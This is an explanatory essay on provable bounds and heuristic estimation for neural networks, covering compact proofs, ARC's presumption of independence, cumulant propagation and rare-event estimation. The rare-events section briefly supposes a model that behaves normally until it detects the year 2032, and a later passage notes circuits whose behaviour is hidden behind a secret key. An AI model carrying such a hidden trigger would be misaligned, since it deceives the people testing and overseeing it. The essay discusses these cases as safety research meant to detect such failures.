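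ARC also argues that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, for example, but nobody has proved it. In an image network, one unit might detect curves and pass its signal to a later curve detector. To guarantee how the later unit behaves, a proof would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal. Researchers usually assume that no such unit exists unless someone finds one. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal", and prefers estimates that make this kind of assumption.

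The small transformer supports ARC's point about error terms, but it also shows that a computer can sometimes prove a lack of structure with little computation, since multiplying out four noise-like remainders proves that they nearly cancel. Unlike π, which has infinitely many digits, a trained network has finitely many weights, and a language model has finitely many inputs up to any fixed length, so enough computation would settle any question about its outputs on those inputs. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, which can grow quickly when nonlinear functions separate the matrices. ARC's conclusion is plausible for large networks, but no theorem shows that trained networks lack short proofs.

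Gross and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach can scale. They argue that "the challenges in proofs are in fact challenges in understanding networks", and they expect bounds to improve as interpretability does. Better interpretability helps only if there is more structure to find, and they suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why random errors don't build up from layer to layer.

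In that case, one could change the network instead of searching for a better explanation. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides by the team behind the study, lists fine-tuning the network, sampling and heuristic arguments as possible ways to deal with the noise. Of these, only fine-tuning keeps a full worst-case guarantee. The slides also list exponential growth with the number of layers as an unsolved problem.

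### Shorter proofs from more structure

The max-of-four transformers have no feed-forward layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that has one, with 512 ReLU units. The transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means it gives the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had checked what the feed-forward layer does by running it on every pair of numbers, but this does not explain how the layer works.

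Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Its units fall into a few groups, each with its own frequency k, and every unit has an angle φ. Apart from a factor that is the same for every possible answer c, the units in one group together contribute approximately

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

to the score for c, where φ goes once around the circle. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 2/3 when c is the correct answer. Each unit adds the area of one rectangle under the curve.

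The error of a rectangle depends on its width, its position and the steepness of the curve, and a proof can bound all three without running the layer on every input. If a group had 116 evenly spaced units with equal weights, the total error would be at most π²/116, or about 0.09. The spacing in the trained transformer suggests that one group has about this many units, but they are less even, so the real bound is larger. Yip and colleagues still proved that the error is smaller than the average size of the integral. The number of steps in this part of the proof grows with the number of units plus 59, whereas brute force evaluates every unit on all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

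The units' contributions cancel for a known reason, much like the terms in a Gauss sum, so the proof needs worst-case bounds only for the deviations from the integral. Supporters of proofs hope for this kind of progress, but the transformer has only one layer and its task has an exact mathematical description.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the same approach to networks that combine elements of a group, such as two rearrangements of a set of objects. The proof compares the trained network with an idealized version based on an interpretation of how it works. It certifies an answer if the idealized version's margin for that answer exceeds the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs. The method gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. In one example, a proof based on the paper's interpretation certified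 100% accuracy, while one based on a rival interpretation certified 0%.

A bound of 0% does not show that the rival interpretation is false, because the interpretation may just be too incomplete to support a proof. But the comparison is useful when two explanations both seem convincing. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that earlier researchers proposed incompatible explanations of these networks, and consider compact proofs a promising way to judge between explanations.

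*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verification software to look for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In tests on vision networks, its algorithms found circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

### Training for verifiability

Certified training makes image classifiers easier to verify but usually less accurate. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried a related method on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a language model's internal signals as a short list of active features, which people can label. If it does not reproduce the signals accurately, the labels may be misleading.

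A verifier bounded the largest error in any coordinate of the signal a sparse autoencoder reproduces when words in the input change to synonyms. For an autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, training with this bound as part of the objective reduced the certified error by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to an average of 13.9. Before this training, the certified errors were larger in GPT-2's later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

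The new training did not make the features themselves stable. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

Ladner and Althoff's results support training for verifiability only in part, because they retrained the autoencoder and left GPT-2 unchanged. The verifier also cannot yet follow a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They therefore verified each layer separately, on a region built from the signals that altered sentences produced at that layer. A guarantee for the full model would have to cover every signal that the allowed sentences could produce at each layer.

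## Estimating instead of bounding, 2022 to 2026

ARC's alternative to a proof is to assume that small error terms cancel until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The resulting best guess has no guarantee, but it can be far closer to the truth than a proved bound.

In the max-of-four transformer, the Frobenius norms of the four noise-like remainders gave a bound 1,500 times too high. The same norms also give a far more accurate estimate, though it cannot serve as a bound. If the remainders are unrelated and the entries of their product behave like draws from a normal distribution, the largest difference between two entries in the same row should be a little over 1, about 40% below the true value of 1.85.

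### The presumption of independence

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed turning such guesses into a formal method. If we can estimate the averages of two quantities X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, the default estimate is

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) studies heuristic arguments that treat two quantities X and Y as independent until someone points out a relation between them. This presumption is the only step in such an argument that need not be logically valid. Cramér's model of the primes relies on it throughout.

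Another of their examples is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can check all 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits to see whether any produces only zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each is all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the probability that at least one is all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

They also work through a small circuit in which the presumption fails. Its three input bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. In one way to build such a circuit, both AND gates require z₁ to differ from z₃. The first also requires at least one of z₁ and z₂ to be 1, and the second also requires at least one of z₂ and z₃ to be 1.

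The condition that z₁ differs from z₃ holds with probability 1/2, and each "at least one" condition holds with probability 3/4. Under the presumption of independence, each AND gate is therefore 1 with probability 3/8, and the estimate for the output is

(3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64.

But the output is 1 for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64. The estimate of 3/8 for each AND gate is correct. The error comes from combining the two estimates as if the gates were independent. Both gates are 1 for two of the eight inputs, a probability of 16/64, while independence would give 9/64. The difference, 7/64, is the covariance between the gates. Each case in which both gates are 1 must be subtracted from both gates' counts, so the covariance is subtracted twice, which gives 30/64 − 14/64 = 16/64.

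Tracking the joint distribution of every pair of gates would fix this estimate. For a large circuit, tracking every combination of gates would take as much work as checking every input, so an estimator has to choose which ones to track. Christiano and colleagues designed an estimator that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

Taking more relations into account does not always improve the estimate. The table adds them one at a time for the circuit just described.

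| Relations taken into account | Chance that both AND gates are 1 | Estimate for the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 30/64 |
| Both gates need z₁ to differ from z₃ | 18/64 | 12/64 |
| The two "at least one" conditions also share z₂ | 20/64 | 8/64 |
| All relations | 16/64 | 16/64 |

The third row uses more correct information than the second but is further from the truth.

### What counts as a good estimate

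Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It always gives a number, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof and gives no answer without one.

Proved bounds alone are a poor basis for an estimate. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are too complicated to analyse. All we can prove about AB is that it lies between 0 and 1. An estimator that takes the midpoint of the proved bounds gives 1/2, although 1/4 would be more sensible. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), for (1 − A)B and for (1 − A)(1 − B), so its four estimates add up to 2, although the products must add up to 1.

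A good estimator should therefore give consistent answers for sums. It should also respect proofs, so if someone has proved that a quantity is nonnegative, its estimate should be nonnegative too. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change its estimates. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

Christiano and colleagues did not require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a perfect reasoner can be unlucky. A more serious problem is that someone can choose which arguments to present. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and an advocate proves the values of only 100 terms, all positive. The estimate rises from 0 to 100, although every proof is valid and the sum is 0. They expect that people who search for misleading arguments will usually find them.

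Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, tried to make the requirements more precise. Their principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrate it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Before any digits are calculated, each is estimated at 4.5, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits bring it to the exact sum, 78. Without calculating any digits, one can prove only that the sum lies between 0 and 180. If the digits were independent, the standard deviation of the sum would be about 13, so a sum of 78 is unsurprising.

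One way to formalize the principle is to require an estimator's prediction of its later estimate to always equal its present estimate. But a programmer could satisfy this rule by handling questions about later estimates as a special case, without improving the estimator. The 2024 paper therefore also considers accuracy, which can be tested without relying on the estimator's predictions about itself. Over a chosen distribution of problems, the estimator's errors must be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors of the answer.

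Both cases studied presented obstacles to accurate estimation. The first was the average product of several normal variables with known correlations. Computing an accurate estimator of a simple linear form is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any logical formula. The second was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by choosing one entry from each row and column. Linear regression on three predictors gave an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned negative values for matrices whose entries were all positive. A natural alternative avoided these impossible values but was not accurate.

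Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed and left open how to formalize the principle. The barriers apply to a general standard for estimators, so they do not rule out good estimates for a particular class of problems.

### Cumulant propagation through one given network

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found such a class. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network like the earlier eight-layer example. The n × n weight matrices have independent normal entries with variance 2/n, as under He's rule, and there are no biases. The task is to estimate the average of each output over random normal inputs, given the weights of one network. This average is usually not zero for a given network, although averaging it over all possible weights would give zero.

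The usual method is sampling, which runs N random inputs through the network and averages the results. Its squared error is about the output's variance divided by N. Cumulant propagation describes the distribution of the signals at each layer by their cumulants and calculates how these change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of order three and above are all zero for a joint normal distribution, so they measure how far the signals depart from one.

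The version that tracks only the first two orders starts with inputs of mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0. If the signals entering a layer have means μ and a covariance table Σ, the weighted sums have exactly the means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.

At each ReLU, the method treats the weighted sum as a normal variable, which lets it calculate the mean and variance of the unit's output exactly. If the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output has mean 0.40σ and variance 0.34σ². To get the covariance between two different units' outputs, the method multiplies the covariance of their sums by the probability that the first sum is positive and by the probability that the second is. It then moves on to the next layer, and the means at the last layer are the estimate.

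The rule for covariances is an approximation that relies on square-root cancellation. If two weighted sums are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the exact covariance of their ReLU outputs is

r/4 + r²/(4π) + …

and the method keeps only the first term. In the first layer, the covariance between two sums is itself a sum of n products of weights. Each product has size about 2/n and a random sign, so the total is about 2/√n. The variance of each sum is about 2, which makes r about 1/√n. At width 256, r is about 0.06 and the first omitted term is only about 2% of the one kept.

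When both signals come from the same unit, r is 1 however wide the network is. Keeping only the first term would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34. The method avoids this error by calculating variances separately.

Higher-order cumulants matter because the weighted sums are not exactly normal after the first layer. A cumulant that involves r different units is roughly a sum of n products with unrelated signs, each of order n^(−r/2), so it has order n^(−(r−1)/2).

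| Cumulant of the weighted sums | Order of size | At width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of two different units | 1/√n | 0.06 |
| Third order, three different units | 1/n | 0.004 |
| Fourth order, four different units | 1/n^1.5 | 0.0002 |
| Fourth order, two units that each appear twice | 1/n | 0.004 |

The last row is larger because its weights are squared, so their signs cannot make the products cancel. If the method tracks all orders up to K and handles these repeated units correctly, its squared error is of order 1/n^K. For odd K, it must also track one number that summarizes the repeated terms of the next order.

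When Wu and colleagues removed the special treatment of repeated units, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### The theorem and the experiments

Sampling needs about n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of cumulant propagation matches this for any fixed number of layers. When ε is at most of order 1/n, storing the higher cumulants more compactly reduces the work to order n/ε², which makes the method faster than sampling for wide networks by a factor of about n, ignoring constants.

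The proof covers only networks whose activation functions (the nonlinear functions between layers) are polynomials. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the result to extend to it. The theorem also covers only the average squared error over random weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of networks can have a squared error more than 100 times this average, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

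The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers and widths up to 256. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion random inputs through the networks to find the true averages. They compared squared errors for the same number of arithmetic operations. At width 256, the best versions of the method had errors about 1,000 times smaller than those of sampling with 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to order four. An established refinement of sampling that spreads its inputs more evenly reduced the error by a factor of only 1 to 10.

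The estimates become less accurate with depth because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K for L hidden layers, which roughly fits their measurements. At K = 4, going from 2 hidden layers to 8 would multiply the squared error by 256. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse.

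Counting operations also makes the new method look better than its current software performs. The counts leave out redundant calculations that a better program could avoid, and some minor steps run slowly. Measured by running time, the method still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, but its performance relative to sampling was generally worse than the operation counts suggested. ARC has since opened a competition for better algorithms on the same kind of network. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the later rounds have a total prize pool of at least $100,000.

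### Rare events

Sampling does worst at estimating the probability of a rare event. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains that this matters for AI safety because a failure too rare to show up in tests may become common when conditions change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

To test estimates of rare-event probabilities, Wu and colleagues took networks with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to order three, which took about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs.

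For an event with a probability of 1 in 570,000, a sample of about 5,700 inputs has a 99% chance of containing no example, which makes the estimate zero. If an example does appear, the estimate is at least 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a typical relative error below 30% at such probabilities, and it continued to beat every alternative tested until the probability fell close to 1 in 57 million.

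One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the last weighted sum by sampling, then assumed a normal distribution. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Tiny departures from a normal distribution can greatly change the probability of an extreme value, even when they barely affect the average.

### The conjecture that estimates can match sampling

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes a general principle behind these results. For every type of network, there should be an estimator that does at least as well as sampling if it receives a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. With the time that sampling needs for 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most

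ε² × variance of the output.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this, but gives an example. Suppose an estimator has no informative explanation and starts from an estimate of 0. It then checks 100 of the network's 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return only 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural evidence that the other inputs also give 1.

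An explanation could make the task trivial by stating the answer. To prevent this, the conjecture splits the input into two parts. The estimator has to answer a different question for each value of the first part, and its error is averaged over all those values.

ARC's argument for the conjecture is that any large departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple estimate gives 50%. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. The cause may be correlations between the circuit's gates, which the explanation can include. Or the output may depend on only 10 of the bits and happen to be 1 for about 502 of their 1,024 combinations instead of 512. This is an ordinary random fluctuation with no further explanation, but an estimator that is given the list of relevant bits can check all 1,024 combinations.

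Wu and colleagues point out that the conjecture implies one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Random networks are a much easier case, because their weights need no explanation beyond being random.

### Trained networks and worst inputs

Cumulant propagation has no guarantee once training gives the weights structure. The Alignment Research Center does not expect it to work even for a network with one very wide hidden layer if the output weights are chosen in the worst possible way. The method drops high-order cumulants because they are small and their signs are unrelated, but weights chosen this way can align those signs. The parity signs described earlier are an extreme case because their dependence does not show up in any covariance.

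In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks in which only the output weights are trained. It supplies the important structure as part of the explanation and calculates the effects of that structure separately. For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but they leave this to future work.

They also used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the sampling errors in ordinary training are unrelated from step to step and partly cancel, whereas the estimator's errors can accumulate in the same direction. Biased rounding errors accumulate the same way in long sums.

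Even a perfect estimate of an average over inputs does not bound the worst case. If a network fails on a random input with probability 10⁻³⁰, an attacker may still find an input that makes it fail. ARC proposes searching for input distributions that make failures more likely, while training the model to fail less often on them. The estimator then has to work for those distributions too, but the theorem covers only independent normal inputs.

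Independence assumptions are riskiest for rare failures. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. If an explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it. But if the explanation omits a shared cause, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

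### Outside criticism

Some critics point out that ARC mainly compares its methods with the simplest kind of sampling. Importance sampling, a more sophisticated kind, draws more inputs from the regions that matter most and then corrects for the oversampling. It also exploits the structure of the problem, so the benefit may come from understanding that structure, whether or not the method uses samples.

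ARC replies that a sophisticated sampling program is a function of its random choices. If the conjecture holds for that function, a mechanistic estimator can match the program's accuracy in the time of a single run. ARC acknowledges a technical gap in this reply. The reply also assumes the conjecture, so it is not evidence for the conjecture.

Another objection is that proofs and statistical guesses are separate things. A researcher who had spent about three months at ARC argued that successful guesses about the primes show only that simple models often fit, and give no reason to expect one theory to cover both proofs and guesses.

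The same critic later withdrew part of this objection because of the no-coincidence principle, mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that a sufficiently extreme coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, a circuit with 5-bit outputs might never produce 00000 on any of its many inputs. This could be because its last output bit depends on only three input bits and happens to be 1 for all eight combinations, which has a 1 in 256 chance, or because a theorem rules out 00000. A complete account of such circuits would need both statistical arguments and proofs.

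ARC has stated a computational version of the principle as a conjecture. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes testing it in wide random networks whose activation function has an average output of zero. These networks have nearly independent outputs, so a striking pattern in one of them would need an explanation. ReLU networks do not qualify, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

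An explanation for a circuit's behaviour can exist even if nobody can find it. For example, cryptographers can build circuits whose unusual behaviour follows from a secret key but looks random without it. ARC therefore proposes building the explanation of a trained network during training, using a program that tracks each step and takes about as long to run as the training itself. Tracking how the structure arises may avoid the need to decode the finished network, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a deep network.
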